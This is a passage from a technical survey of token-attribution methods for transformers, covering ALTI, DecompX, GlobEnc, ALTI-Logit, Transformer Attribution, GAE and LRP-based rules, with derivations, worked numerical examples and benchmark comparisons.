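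They also matched each word in an English translation to the highest-scoring word in the German original. In the best layer, the error rate against human alignments was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with vector lengths. Like a localization test, this test measures agreement with people more than faithfulness.

### The rest of the attention block

The residual connection and LayerNorm come right after attention, and Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the measure to both. BERT applies LayerNorm after the addition, so the vector to normalize is $u_i = \sum_j u_{ij}$, with

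$$u_{ij} = \sum_h a^{(h)}_{ij} f^{(h)}(x_j) + [\,i=j\,]\,x_i .$$

The bracket is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, so the residual vector goes to the token's own term. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, which means we can do it for each term separately. Only the division needs the whole vector:

$$T_{ij} = \gamma\odot\frac{u_{ij} - \mathrm{mean}(u_{ij})}{\sigma(u_i)}, \qquad y_i = \sum_j T_{ij} + \text{biases}.$$

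Here $\sigma(u_i)$ is the standard deviation of the entries of $u_i$. For a given input, this splits the block's output exactly. But it treats $\sigma(u_i)$ and the attention weights as constants, although both depend on the tokens. All the methods in this section therefore miss any effect that a word like "but" has through the attention weights.

Kobayashi and colleagues used this split to check rollout's assumption that attention and the residual connection contribute equally. They compared the combined length of the other tokens' terms with the length of a token's own term. In BERT-base, the share from other tokens averaged 18.8%. That share would be 97.1% based on raw attention weights and 48.6% under rollout's equal split, so rollout overstates the mixing in each block by a factor of about 2.6.

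### ALTI step by step

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, keep this split but object to measuring each $T_{ij}$ by its length. Length ignores direction, so a vector that pulls against the output counts as much as one that builds it. The Euclidean length also squares each entry, and a few entries in these models are so large that they dominate the result. Their method, ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), instead asks how close each vector comes to the output:

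1. Compute the vectors $T_{ij}$ and the block's output $y_i$.
2. Measure the distance between them as the sum of absolute differences, $d_{ij} = \|y_i - T_{ij}\|_1$.
3. Turn distance into closeness, setting negative values to zero, and divide by the total so that the contributions to each token sum to 1:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - d_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - d_{ik})} .$$

4. Put the contributions of each layer into a matrix and multiply the matrices as in rollout. There is no need to mix in an identity matrix, because the $T_{ij}$ already include the residual connection.

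Suppose three tokens contribute the vectors below and there are no biases. The output is then $y = (2, 4)$, with $\|y\|_1 = 6$.

| Token | $T$ | Euclidean length | Distance to $y$ | Closeness | ALTI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | 4.1 | 5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| B | (1, 2) | 2.2 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| C | (−3, 1) | 3.2 | 8 | −2 | 0 |

Token B ranks last by length but first by ALTI, and the individual entries show why. An entry adds to a token's closeness if it has the same sign as the output's entry and is no larger. An entry with the opposite sign reduces the closeness, and so does any excess over the output's entry. Token A's first entry is 4 and the output's is 2, so the excess of 2 cancels all the closeness that entry would have added.

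This penalty on A is debatable, since A overshoots only because C pulls the other way. If we measured each vector by its dot product with $y$, A would come first with 12, ahead of B with 10 and C with −2. The formula can also leave the shares undefined. For example, if the output has a single entry of 1, made up of 3 and −2, both tokens get zero. Given these problems, the case for using ALTI depends on its test results.

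### How ALTI did in tests

Ferrando and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on three sets of reviews and on predicting whether a masked verb is singular or plural. They measured comprehensiveness as an average over several amounts of removed text, so the numbers are not comparable with those for integrated gradients on discretized paths. These are results for BERT (higher is better):

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Verb number |
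|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout of attention weights | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Rollout of vector lengths | 0.134 | 0.148 | 0.273 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI with Euclidean distance | 0.300 | 0.286 | 0.374 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

Replacing attention weights with vector lengths helps, but not enough to match integrated gradients. Using distances instead of lengths helps more on the reviews, and the choice of distance makes little difference for BERT.

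ALTI came first or tied for first on comprehensiveness and sufficiency in every combination of model and dataset. Ferrando and colleagues report that it beat integrated gradients by an average of 58% on comprehensiveness and 38% on sufficiency. These figures match the averages over BERT's four datasets, but the comprehensiveness advantage over all three models in their tables is 39%. They also report two different comprehensiveness scores for BERT on the Yelp reviews, 0.255 and 0.221, and using the lower one would reduce the 58% to about 51%.

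The gradient methods may have been at a disadvantage because the comparison discarded the signs of their scores. Without signs, a word that is strong evidence against the predicted class ranks near the top, even though removing it raises that class's probability. ALTI was unaffected because its scores are unsigned. It traces how tokens mix into the class token but does not take the classifier into account, so like rollout it gives the same map for every class.

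Another test used ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. ALTI's scores agreed more closely across the models than the gradient methods' scores did. This is weak evidence for faithfulness, because models that make the same predictions may still rely on different words.

### Adding the feed-forward layer and the output

ALTI stops at the end of the attention block. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) also includes the second residual connection and the second LayerNorm. It measures vector lengths and combines the layers by rollout. It leaves out the feed-forward layer because that layer's activation function is non-linear, so the output doesn't split into one term per token. The feed-forward layer still affects the standard deviation in the second LayerNorm, but *GlobEnc* doesn't count any content the layer adds or erases.

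Their main test was the rank correlation with the norm of Gradient×Input. On SST-2 it was 0.73 with the first residual connection, fell to −0.21 when they added the first LayerNorm, and rose to 0.77 when they added the second. They found that the two LayerNorms have extreme gains in the same entries but in opposite directions, and suspect that the effects partly cancel. ALTI does well with only the first LayerNorm, and its results hardly changed when Ferrando and colleagues added the second. The drop to −0.21 therefore seems to come from measuring vector lengths, as we would expect from their objection to large entries.

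High agreement with Gradient×Input also can't show that a method is better than Gradient×Input. In the ALTI experiments with BERT on SST-2, GlobEnc's comprehensiveness was 0.174, slightly below the 0.199 for the same Gradient×Input norm.

**DecompX.** Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, stopped reducing the vectors to single numbers between layers. Suppose an intermediate vector (1, 1) consists of (1, 0) from one token and (0, 1) from another, and the next layer reads only the second entry. Rollout would split the credit equally, although all of it belongs to the second token. DecompX keeps a separate vector $x^{\ell}_{i\leftarrow k}$ for the part of token $i$ at layer $\ell$ that comes from input token $k$, and sends each part through the network:

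$$x^{\ell}_i = \sum_k x^{\ell}_{i\leftarrow k} .$$

Attention, residual connections and LayerNorm act on the parts as before. For the activation function $\phi$, DecompX substitutes a straight line through the origin. If a neuron's input is $\zeta = \sum_k \zeta_k$, token $k$ receives

$$\theta\,\zeta_k, \qquad \theta = \frac{\phi(\zeta)}{\zeta}.$$

All tokens share the same slope, so the parts add up to the true output. For GELU, the slope is always between 0 and 1, so the scores can't grow without bound.

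The linear approximation can hide suppression. If one token contributes 3 to a ReLU's input and another contributes −4, the input is −1, so the output and the slope are 0 and both tokens get zero. Without the second token, the output would have been 3, so the approximation misses that token's large effect. Modarressi and colleagues say that using a different slope for each token might capture more, but would need a more thorough justification.

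DecompX also has to assign the biases, which belong to no token. It divides each bias among the tokens in proportion to the absolute dot product of the bias with each token's part. It then sends the class token's parts through the classifier. This gives each token a positive or negative score for each class, and the scores for a class sum to its logit.

Modarressi and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens and averaged the fall in the predicted class's probability over several masking levels. The models were BERT classifiers for film reviews (SST-2), for whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), for whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) and for hate speech (HateXplain):

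| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| DecompX without biases | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.437 | 0.615 |
| DecompX without feed-forward layers | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| DecompX without the classifier | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

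ALTI won on every dataset in its own paper, but integrated gradients beats it on two of the four datasets here. The classifier contributes most to DecompX's score. Without it, DecompX loses more than half its score on SST-2 and falls below ALTI on two datasets. This version has to use the lengths of the final vectors, so its scores have no signs and aren't specific to a class. The gradient methods in the comparison also used norms, so part of DecompX's lead may come from being the only method with signed scores. Assigning the biases makes the scores add up to the logit but barely affects the ranking.

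**ALTI-Logit.** Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, designed a method for models that generate text. Because of the residual connections, the final vector at the predicting position $t$ is the token's embedding plus the outputs of all the attention and feed-forward layers. Let $w$ be the row of the output matrix that belongs to the predicted token. Setting aside the final LayerNorm, its logit is

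$$w\cdot x_t^{0} + \sum_\ell w\cdot \mathrm{attn}_t^{\ell} + \sum_\ell w\cdot \mathrm{ff}_t^{\ell} .$$

Each attention output is a sum of per-token vectors, so we know how many logits each intermediate vector adds. ALTI's matrices let us trace these contributions back to the input tokens. In the paper's example, the model predicts "time", and two intermediate vectors add 10 and 4 logits. The word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so its score is $10\cdot\tfrac12 + 4\cdot\tfrac14 = 6$ logits. Subtracting the scores for an alternative token gives a contrastive explanation of the kind Yin and Neubig proposed.

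ALTI-Logit doesn't have to approximate the activation function because it never traces the feed-forward outputs back to the input. If attention brings in a word and a feed-forward layer turns it into support for the prediction, the word gets no credit for that support. The method also reduces contributions to single numbers between layers, so it would split the vector (1, 1) in the earlier example equally.

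Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit on GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM, using tasks where a known word determines the right answer, such as the subject that fixes the form of a verb. ALTI-Logit ranked that word higher than gradient and leave-one-out methods. A simpler version that skips the tracing did about as well, except when the word was far from the prediction.

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, later found a mistake in the verb test, which counted the first subject in the sentence as the right answer even when it belonged to a different verb. With their corrected data, the score for the small GPT-2 model rose from about 0.60 to 0.81 (1 means the right word always ranked first). On a Llama 3.2 model, ALTI-Logit's maps also gave a lot of importance to the special token that opens every text.

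### Relation to methods for convolutional networks

This line of work began with attention weights and tried to correct them. The vector-length measure, ALTI, GlobEnc and ALTI-Logit are all new rules built for attention. Kobayashi and colleagues don't derive their vector-length measure from Grad-CAM or LRP, and the distance in ALTI has no counterpart in either method.

The later methods nevertheless ended up similar to LRP. Arras and colleagues point out that ALTI-Logit, like an extension of LRP to transformers, treats the attention weights and LayerNorm's standard deviation as constants.

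DecompX is even closer to LRP, because it replaces each neuron's activation function with a line through the origin. This divides the neuron's output among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, which is LRP's proportional rule applied forward. If DecompX and the proportional rule treat the same quantities as constants and give no share to the biases, they must produce identical token scores, because both multiply the same matrices in a different order.

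Running the rule backward takes much less compute and memory for a single output. For a text of 128 tokens, DecompX stores $128 \times 128 \times 768$ numbers per layer, or about 12.6 million, while BERT-base needs about 98,000. Modarressi and colleagues cite limited resources as the reason for not testing larger models such as GPT-2. The derivation of DecompX and its treatment of biases are new, but someone starting from LRP could have reached most of the rule.

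## Combining attention maps with class gradients

Rollout combines attention from all the layers but gives the same map for every class. Multiplying attention weights by their gradients makes the map depend on the class, but ALBEF and similar systems do this in only one block. Two methods by the same three researchers weight attention by its gradients and combine the results across layers.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) weighted each block's attention map by gradients and LRP relevance, then combined the blocks as rollout does. Chefer et al. later called this method Transformer Attribution. Three months after that paper, *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) replaced the relevance with the attention weights and extended the method to cross-attention.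 This version is usually abbreviated as GAE.

### Passing relevance through a block

Transformer Attribution assigns the chosen class a relevance of 1 and passes it back through the network. Its general rule gives each input a share of the relevance proportional to the input's value times the derivative of the output with respect to that input. Ali and colleagues later obtained the same formula by rewriting Gradient×Input.

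For linear layers, a common LRP rule counts an input only if its value and its weight are both positive. That suits a ReLU network, where no activation is negative. GELU can output negative numbers, and a negative activation times a negative weight is a positive contribution that this rule misses. Chefer and colleagues therefore go by the sign of the product:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(x_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_{i'} (x_{i'} w_{i'j})^+}\,R_j ,$$

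where $(\cdot)^+$ sets negative numbers to zero. Suppose a neuron with relevance 2 receives contributions of 3, 1 and −2, and the 1 comes from two negative factors. The common rule assigns 2, 0 and 0, and the new one 1.5, 0.5 and 0. Apart from biases, this is the second fix that Bach and colleagues proposed in 2015, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.

A residual connection adds two vectors that the network computed from the input, so both must receive relevance. The general rule splits the relevance in proportion to the two terms and preserves the total. But when the terms nearly cancel, the shares become very large, as they do under LRP's proportional rule.

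Attention multiplies the matrix of attention weights by the matrix of value vectors. The general rule assigns the full relevance to each factor, because the product is proportional to either one when the other is fixed. Chefer and colleagues prove that this doubles the total relevance.

They fix both problems with one normalization. Let $S$ be the relevance that arrives, and let $S_u$ and $S_v$ be the totals that the general rule gives to the two inputs $u$ and $v$. The new relevance of $u$ is

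$$\bar R^{u} = R^{u}\cdot\frac{|S_u|}{|S_u|+|S_v|}\cdot\frac{S}{S_u},$$

and the formula for $v$ is the same with the letters exchanged. The two new totals add up to $S$, and neither is negative.

In an attention product, $S_u$ and $S_v$ are always equal, so the attention weights and the value vectors each get half the relevance. For the earlier product of 3 and 4, each share is 6. The paper gives no argument for preferring this split.

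At a residual connection, the normalization can turn evidence against a class into evidence for it. If the two branches receive 3 and −1 from a total relevance of 2, the normalization changes their totals to 1.5 and 0.5 and flips the sign of every score in the second branch. It also bounds only each branch's total, so it may leave scores of 100 and −99 within one branch unchanged because they sum to 1.

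### From relevance to a map

At each block, the method takes the relevance $R_\ell^{(h)}$ of the attention weights in head $h$ and multiplies it entry by entry with the gradient $\nabla A_\ell^{(h)}$, the derivative of the class score with respect to the same weights. It sets negative products to zero, averages over the heads and adds the identity matrix for the residual connection. The last step multiplies the blocks together:

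$$\bar A_\ell = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \big(\nabla A_\ell^{(h)}\odot R_\ell^{(h)}\big)^+, \qquad C = \bar A_L \cdots \bar A_1 .$$

As in rollout, the class token's row of $C$ gives the saliency map. The relevance adds up to 1 at every layer, but it is only used to weight the attention maps, so the final scores have no fixed sum.

### Tests on ImageNet and film reviews

Chefer and colleagues ran two perturbation tests on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with ViT-Base. The *positive* test masks the highest-scoring pixels first, so a good map makes accuracy fall quickly. The *negative* test masks the lowest-scoring pixels first, so a good map makes accuracy fall slowly. Both tests measure the area under the accuracy curve as the share of masked pixels rises from 10% to 90%. A segmentation test compared the maps with object outlines in 4,276 images.

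| Method | Positive (lower is better) | Negative (higher is better) | Pixel accuracy | Mean overlap with outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 41.94 | 43.49 | 51.09 | 32.89 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 64.44 | 40.82 |
| Raw attention, last block | 23.99 | 45.55 | 67.84 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 73.54 | 55.42 |
| LRP relevance of the last block's attention | 19.64 | 50.49 | 76.31 | 57.94 |
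| Transformer Attribution | 17.03 | 54.16 | 79.70 | 61.95 |
| Transformer Attribution, last block only | 18.01 | 52.43 | 78.32 | 59.93 |
| Transformer Attribution, attention weights instead of gradients | 18.23 | 52.88 | 77.66 | 59.88 |

Transformer Attribution scores best on every measure, though it leads rollout by only about one point in the negative test. Unlike rollout's maps, its maps also depend on the class being explained. Using the true class instead of the predicted one improved its scores to 16.04 and 55.04. LRP's scores hardly changed, so in practice its maps didn't depend on the class. LRP's positive and negative scores are also almost equal, as they would be for a random order of pixels.

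The last two rows give results with parts of the method removed. Using only the last block makes the results one to two points worse, so most of the gain over raw attention comes from weighting a single map well. Using only a block near the input is much worse, with scores of 27.33 and 37.42 in the perturbation tests.

Chefer and colleagues' Grad-CAM baseline uses the last block's attention weights, with the 12 heads as channels, instead of the usual token vectors. Wall and colleagues call this location $\mathcal{F}_2$. Chefer and colleagues say this was the best version they found, but its poor scores are evidence about only one of the many possible Grad-CAM maps.

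The rollout baseline multiplies the matrices $I + W_\ell$ without halving them. This scales every score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change.

For text, they fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews and compared each method's 10 to 80 highest-scoring tokens with the passages people marked as reasons for the rating. In their plot of F1 scores, Transformer Attribution came out ahead at every number of tokens. Like the segmentation test, this measures agreement with people. It may also penalize precise explanations, because the annotators marked whole sentences. This helped the last-block relevance map, which highlighted positive and negative words together. In the printed examples, rollout mostly highlighted the separator token, and Grad-CAM often highlighted evidence for the opposite rating. Transformer Attribution could find evidence for either rating, even within a single word.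 BERT splits "joyless" into "joy" and "less", and each piece supported a different rating.

### Replacing relevance with attention weights

LRP needs a custom version of every layer in the network, whereas a few lines of code in the attention modules are enough to collect attention weights and gradients. Transformer Attribution also has no rule for cross-attention. For GAE, Chefer and colleagues therefore put the attention weights in place of the relevance:

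$$\bar A = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \big(\nabla A^{(h)}\odot A^{(h)}\big)^+ .$$

Tiong and colleagues later used the same product on a single cross-attention layer. Suppose we are explaining "boxer" for the photograph of a dog and a cat, and the class token attends to one patch of each animal through two heads:

| | Dog patch | Cat patch |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1: weight × gradient | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 0.3 × (−1) = −0.3 |
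| Head 2: weight × gradient | 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Average attention weight | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| GAE | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The average attention weight is higher for the cat, but the GAE score is higher for the dog. If we kept the negative products, the scores would be 0.45 and 0.05.

GAE then updates a set of relevance matrices from the first layer to the last. Let $s$ and $q$ be two groups of tokens, such as words and image patches. The matrix $R^{ss}$ records how much each $s$ token draws on the $s$ tokens, and $R^{sq}$ records how much it draws on the $q$ tokens. Before any attention, each token contains only its own information, so $R^{ss}$ starts as the identity and $R^{sq}$ as zero.

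**Self-attention** within $s$ changes both matrices:

$$R^{ss} \leftarrow R^{ss} + \bar A R^{ss}, \qquad R^{sq} \leftarrow R^{sq} + \bar A R^{sq} .$$

The second update is needed because a word that has already taken in image information passes it on to the words that attend to it. In a model with only one group of tokens, only the first update applies, and it gives the same product of matrices $I + \bar A$ as before.

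**Cross-attention**, where $s$ supplies the queries and $q$ the keys and values, uses

$$R^{sq} \leftarrow R^{sq} + (\tilde R^{ss})^{\top}\bar A\,\tilde R^{qq}, \qquad R^{ss} \leftarrow R^{ss} + \bar A R^{qs} .$$

The tilde denotes a normalization that subtracts the identity, divides each row by its sum and adds the identity back. Chefer and colleagues normalize this way because multiplying by gradients tends to make the accumulated entries small, and they want a token's own content and its context to count equally.

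The factor $\tilde R^{qq}$ follows from the reasoning behind rollout, since a patch that a word attends to already contains information from other patches. The factor $(\tilde R^{ss})^{\top}$ is harder to justify. The attention layer adds information from the patches to the word's vector regardless of what that vector already contains, so the same reasoning would give only $\bar A\,\tilde R^{qq}$.

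**Encoder-decoder models** process the input in an encoder and build the output in a decoder, whose tokens attend to each other and to the encoder's result. The encoder uses only the first self-attention update. The decoder uses both self-attention updates and the cross-attention update of $R^{sq}$. It doesn't need the other cross-attention update because no information flows from the decoder to the encoder. In an object detector, each decoder token represents one possible object, and its row of $R^{sq}$ gives the map for that object.

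For a classifier, the user again reads the class token's row. In LXMERT, an image-text model with cross-attention in both directions, the class token is one of the text tokens. Its row in the text-to-text matrix scores the words, and its row in the text-to-image matrix scores the image regions.

### How GAE performed

On ImageNet, the two methods perform almost equally. GAE scores 17.32 in the positive test and 54.61 in the negative test, compared with 17.03 and 54.16 for Transformer Attribution.

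For LXMERT, Chefer and colleagues used 10,000 questions about images and removed either image regions or words. Accuracy never reaches zero, because the model can still guess from the part that remains.

| Method | Image, positive | Image, negative | Text, positive | Text, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 57.23 | 58.64 | 39.29 | 32.05 |
| Grad-CAM | 59.21 | 60.08 | 34.14 | 37.99 |
| Raw attention | 54.17 | 61.34 | 32.56 | 38.32 |
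| Transformer Attribution | 52.75 | 61.46 | 21.68 | 48.24 |
| GAE with LRP relevance | 51.10 | 62.41 | 21.68 | 48.25 |
| GAE | 51.10 | 63.24 | 21.61 | 48.70 |

Adding LRP relevance back to GAE doesn't improve its results on any of the four measures, which is good evidence for leaving it out. On text, rollout does worse than a random order would, since removing its lowest-scoring words reduces the model's performance more than removing its highest-scoring ones.

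The largest gain was on DETR, an encoder-decoder model that draws boxes around objects. The researchers turned each object's map into an outline and compared it with the annotated one. They lowered the required overlap from 0.5 to 0.2 and left out small objects to get usable numbers. GAE reached an average precision of 13.1, compared with 7.2 for Transformer Attribution, 5.6 for raw attention, 2.3 for Grad-CAM and 0.1 for rollout.

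None of the older multi-layer methods had a rule for cross-attention, so Chefer and colleagues had to invent one for each baseline. Rollout's score of 0.1 may reflect their extension more than rollout itself. The DETR result does show that GAE handles cross-attention better than these improvised extensions.

They also tested GAE with parts removed. Without the normalization, the DETR score fell from 13.1 to 11.7. Without both self-attention factors in the cross-attention update, it fell to 11.5, but they did not test removing the doubtful left factor alone. The score fell to 0.1 when each update replaced the old matrix instead of adding to it. On LXMERT, that change made the positive and negative scores practically identical, so the ranking no longer distinguished important inputs from unimportant ones.

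### Which steps have a derivation

Both methods combine proven steps with choices justified by test results. Chefer and colleagues say their goal is to improve performance on the accepted benchmarks.

The proofs cover only the relevance calculation in Transformer Attribution. They show that addition conserves relevance, that matrix multiplication doubles it, and that the normalization restores the total. GAE omits this calculation, so the proofs don't apply to it, yet it performs about as well. The relevance calculation therefore seems to contribute little to Transformer Attribution's success.

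The product of relevance and gradient has no derivation. If the general rule applied in every layer without the normalization, the relevance of an attention weight $a$ would be $a\,\partial f/\partial a$, up to a constant. Multiplying by the gradient again would give $a\,(\partial f/\partial a)^2$, which has the same sign whether the connection raises or lowers the class score. The actual rules differ from this case, but the paper doesn't explain what the product is meant to measure. GAE's version, $a\,\partial f/\partial a$, is easier to interpret because it is Gradient×Input applied to attention weights.

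Because the rule removes negative products, no token can count against a class, as in rollout. To see the effect of "thin" in the review sentence, the user has to explain the "negative" class separately. The map also leaves out the help a token gives a class by weakening another token that would have lowered the class score.

Averaging the heads is less arbitrary here than in rollout, because the gradient has already weighted each entry by its effect on the output.

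Multiplying the blocks together is harder to defend. Let $E_\ell$ be the block map without the identity. Then

$$(I+E_L)\cdots(I+E_1) = I + \sum_\ell E_\ell + \text{products of two or more } E_\ell .$$

If the entries are small, the products hardly matter, and the class token's map is roughly the sum of its maps in the separate blocks. The method then largely ignores information that reached the class token through another patch, which rollout was meant to trace. If the entries are large, the products count the later blocks twice, because the gradient of an attention weight in an early block already includes that weight's effect through the later blocks.

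Finally, both methods score tokens only through attention maps. The value vectors and feed-forward layers affect the size of the gradients, but the methods don't track what they add to or remove from a token's representation.

Both methods are **new rules**, because no older method contained the updates for combining blocks and groups of tokens.

### Later variants and their results

Some successors change how much each head contributes. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2024) keeps the Transformer Attribution formula but lets relevance pass only through selected heads. A head is selected if its largest attention weight falls on the same relative position, such as the next token, more than 80% of the time, or if it regularly picks out one of four grammatical relations, such as a verb's subject. The paper reports gains over earlier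 methods of more than 3.56% on two perturbation measures for text classification and 33.02% on a precision measure for question answering. The selection assumes that heads with a recognizable grammatical or positional role matter most to the model.

Jo, Jang and Park (2025), in *GMAR*, return to plain rollout and weight each head by the size of its gradient:

$$w_h = \frac{\|G_h\|}{\sum_{h'}\|G_{h'}\|},$$

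where $G_h$ contains the gradients of the predicted class score for head $h$ and the norm is L1 or L2. A norm has no sign, so a head that lowers the class score counts as much as one that raises it. The published algorithm also adds the identity after multiplying by a layer's attention instead of before. Taken literally, this leaves out the path that uses attention in layer 1 and the residual connection in layer 2.

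On a ViT-Large model fine-tuned for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, the L2 version improved rollout's deletion score from 12.17 to 10.64 (lower is better) and its insertion score from 11.97 to 12.16. Grad-CAM had the best deletion score, 10.09, and the worst insertion score, 10.75.

GMAR's gain over rollout did not hold for the breast MRI classifier that Poolpol and colleagues studied. The L1 version of GMAR had a deletion score of 0.445 and an insertion score of 0.531, while plain rollout had 0.413 and 0.565. When they averaged GMAR's maps over all the classes, the deletion score barely changed, at 0.444. This is consistent with GMAR's use of a norm, which lets little class information into the map.

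In the same study, Gradient Attention Rollout tied with Grad-CAM for the best deletion score. It adds gradients to rollout, as GAE does, though Poolpol and colleagues give no formula for it. Averaging its maps over the classes worsened the deletion score from 0.336 to 0.409, about the same as plain rollout's. So on this task, the gradients seem to have helped mainly by making the map specific to a class.

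Neither Transformer Attribution nor GAE appears in the main results of two large comparisons from 2026, though one of the two reuses their perturbation test. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, used it on the full ImageNet validation set with ViT-B/16 and averaged over black, grey and blurred replacements for the masked pixels. These are some of the areas for the predicted class, which are not comparable with the 2020 numbers:

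| Method | Positive (lower is better) | Negative (higher is better) | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.335 | 0.579 | 0.014 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 | 0.635 | 0.251 |
| LeGrad | 0.204 | 0.646 | 0.006 |
| Transition Attention | 0.202 | 0.665 | 0.254 |
| Bidirectional Attention | 0.196 | 0.679 | 0.254 |
| TIS | 0.173 | 0.722 | 1.167 |
| AHA with refinement | 0.149 | 0.738 | 0.547 |

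Transition Attention and Bidirectional Attention combine attention with gradients. LeGrad goes further than GAE by also dropping the attention weights and using only their gradients. All three outperformed integrated gradients here, but on a model with 32 × 32 pixel patches, integrated gradients did better than LeGrad and Transition Attention.

TIS, which removes groups of tokens and measures the effect, beat all three on both models, but on ViT-B/16 it took over four times as long as the slower two. Schinagl and colleagues' own method, AHA, is a separate network that they train to do well in deletion and insertion tests. This training partly explains its lead in a closely related test.

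In the other comparison, *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) cover 13 attribution methods and seven kinds of vision transformer. They could compute rollout only for ViT-B/16, because the other six have no global table of attention from a class token to the patches. Some restrict attention to local windows, and one replaces the softmax with a linear formula. Transformer Attribution and GAE take their image maps from the same kind of table, so they would need further rules for the other six.

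## Relevance propagation with attention and normalization held constant

Chefer and colleagues dropped LRP from their method, but other researchers kept it and looked for simpler ways to propagate relevance through attention and LayerNorm.

### Ranking heads in translation models

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to adapt relevance propagation to transformers in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*. They wanted to know which attention heads matter to a translation, rather than which words. Their models translated English into Russian, German or French, and the encoder had 6 layers of 8 heads.

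The calculation starts from the logit of the most likely next token. It passes relevance back through the decoder and then the encoder, stopping at the layer whose heads are being compared. A head's score is its output neurons' share of the layer's total relevance, averaged over every generated token in a development set.

They took their rules from Ding and colleagues, who had used LRP on earlier translation models in 2017. A weighted sum follows LRP's proportional rule. If a neuron is a product $v = u_1u_2$, each factor gets a share in proportion to its own value:

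$$R(u_1) = \frac{u_1}{u_1+u_2}\,R(v).$$

For the earlier product of 3 and 4, the shares of 12 are about 5.1 and 6.9. This conserves relevance, but the split depends on the arbitrary scale of the factors. Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 2, so the attention weight gets 20% of the relevance. If we make all the value vectors ten times larger and divide the next weight matrix by ten, the network computes the same function, but the attention weight's share falls to 2.4%. Voita and colleagues don't say whether they use this rule where attention weights multiply value vectors. They also ignore activation functions in their published rules and don't mention LayerNorm there.

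In each layer, a few heads received much more relevance than the rest. Many of these heads had a recognizable role, such as attending to a neighbouring word or to a verb's subject. In the first layer, the head with the most relevance attended to rare words. Its attention was spread out, so ranking heads by the size of their attention weights would have missed it.

Voita and colleagues then checked these results by pruning heads. They gave each encoder head a gate that could close during further training, and penalized open gates. On a standard English–Russian dataset, removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered BLEU, a common measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. On film subtitles, removing 44 lowered it by 0.25. The heads with recognizable roles were pruned last. Because the pruning doesn't use LRP, this gives some independent support for the ranking, but the support is limited because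 the further training let some of the remaining heads take over the functions of removed ones.

### Where Gradient×Input gains and loses relevance

Ali and colleagues then turned to token scores. They rewrote Gradient×Input as a relevance rule, which let them compare the total relevance above and below any layer. They made this comparison for the two parts of the transformer that LRP can't handle without modification.

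The first is the attention head. Leave out the value matrix, which we can treat as a separate linear layer, so that the head computes $o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}x_j$. Let $x'_i$ be the token that supplies the query, and let the relevance $R$ of a vector be its dot product with its gradient. In self-attention the same tokens supply queries, keys and values, but the calculation keeps these roles apart. The totals then satisfy

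$$\sum_j R(x_j) + \sum_i R(x'_i) = \sum_i R(o_i) + 2\sum_i \mathrm{Cov}_i(s_{i:},\,x)^{\top}\frac{\partial f}{\partial o_i}.$$

$\mathrm{Cov}_i$ is the covariance between the attention scores $s_{ij}$ and the token vectors $x_j$, with the attention weights of token $i$ as probabilities. It appears twice because the scores depend on both the keys and the queries. Ali and colleagues state the equation for scores and vectors whose averages are zero. The more general version in their appendix reduces to the same formula because subtracting an average doesn't change a covariance.

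The extra term vanishes only if the covariances cancel or have no effect on the output. This is unlikely, because the scores are computed from the same vectors they are compared with. To illustrate the size of the extra term, suppose two tokens have the one-dimensional vectors 1 and −1 and attention scores of 0.55 and −0.55. Their attention weights are then 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$.

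| | Gradient×Input | Attention weights held constant |
|---|---|---|
| First token (key and value) | 0.956 | 0.75 |
| Second token (key and value) | −0.044 | −0.25 |
| Query token | 0.412 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.324 | 0.5 |

The covariance is 0.412, so Gradient×Input distributes a total relevance of $0.5 + 2\times 0.412 = 1.324$, more than two and a half times the incoming 0.5. The covariance could be negative in another head, so some heads get too much weight in the explanation and others too little.

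LayerNorm causes the opposite problem. Without the learned gain and bias,

$$\sum_r R(x_r) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_r R(y_r).$$

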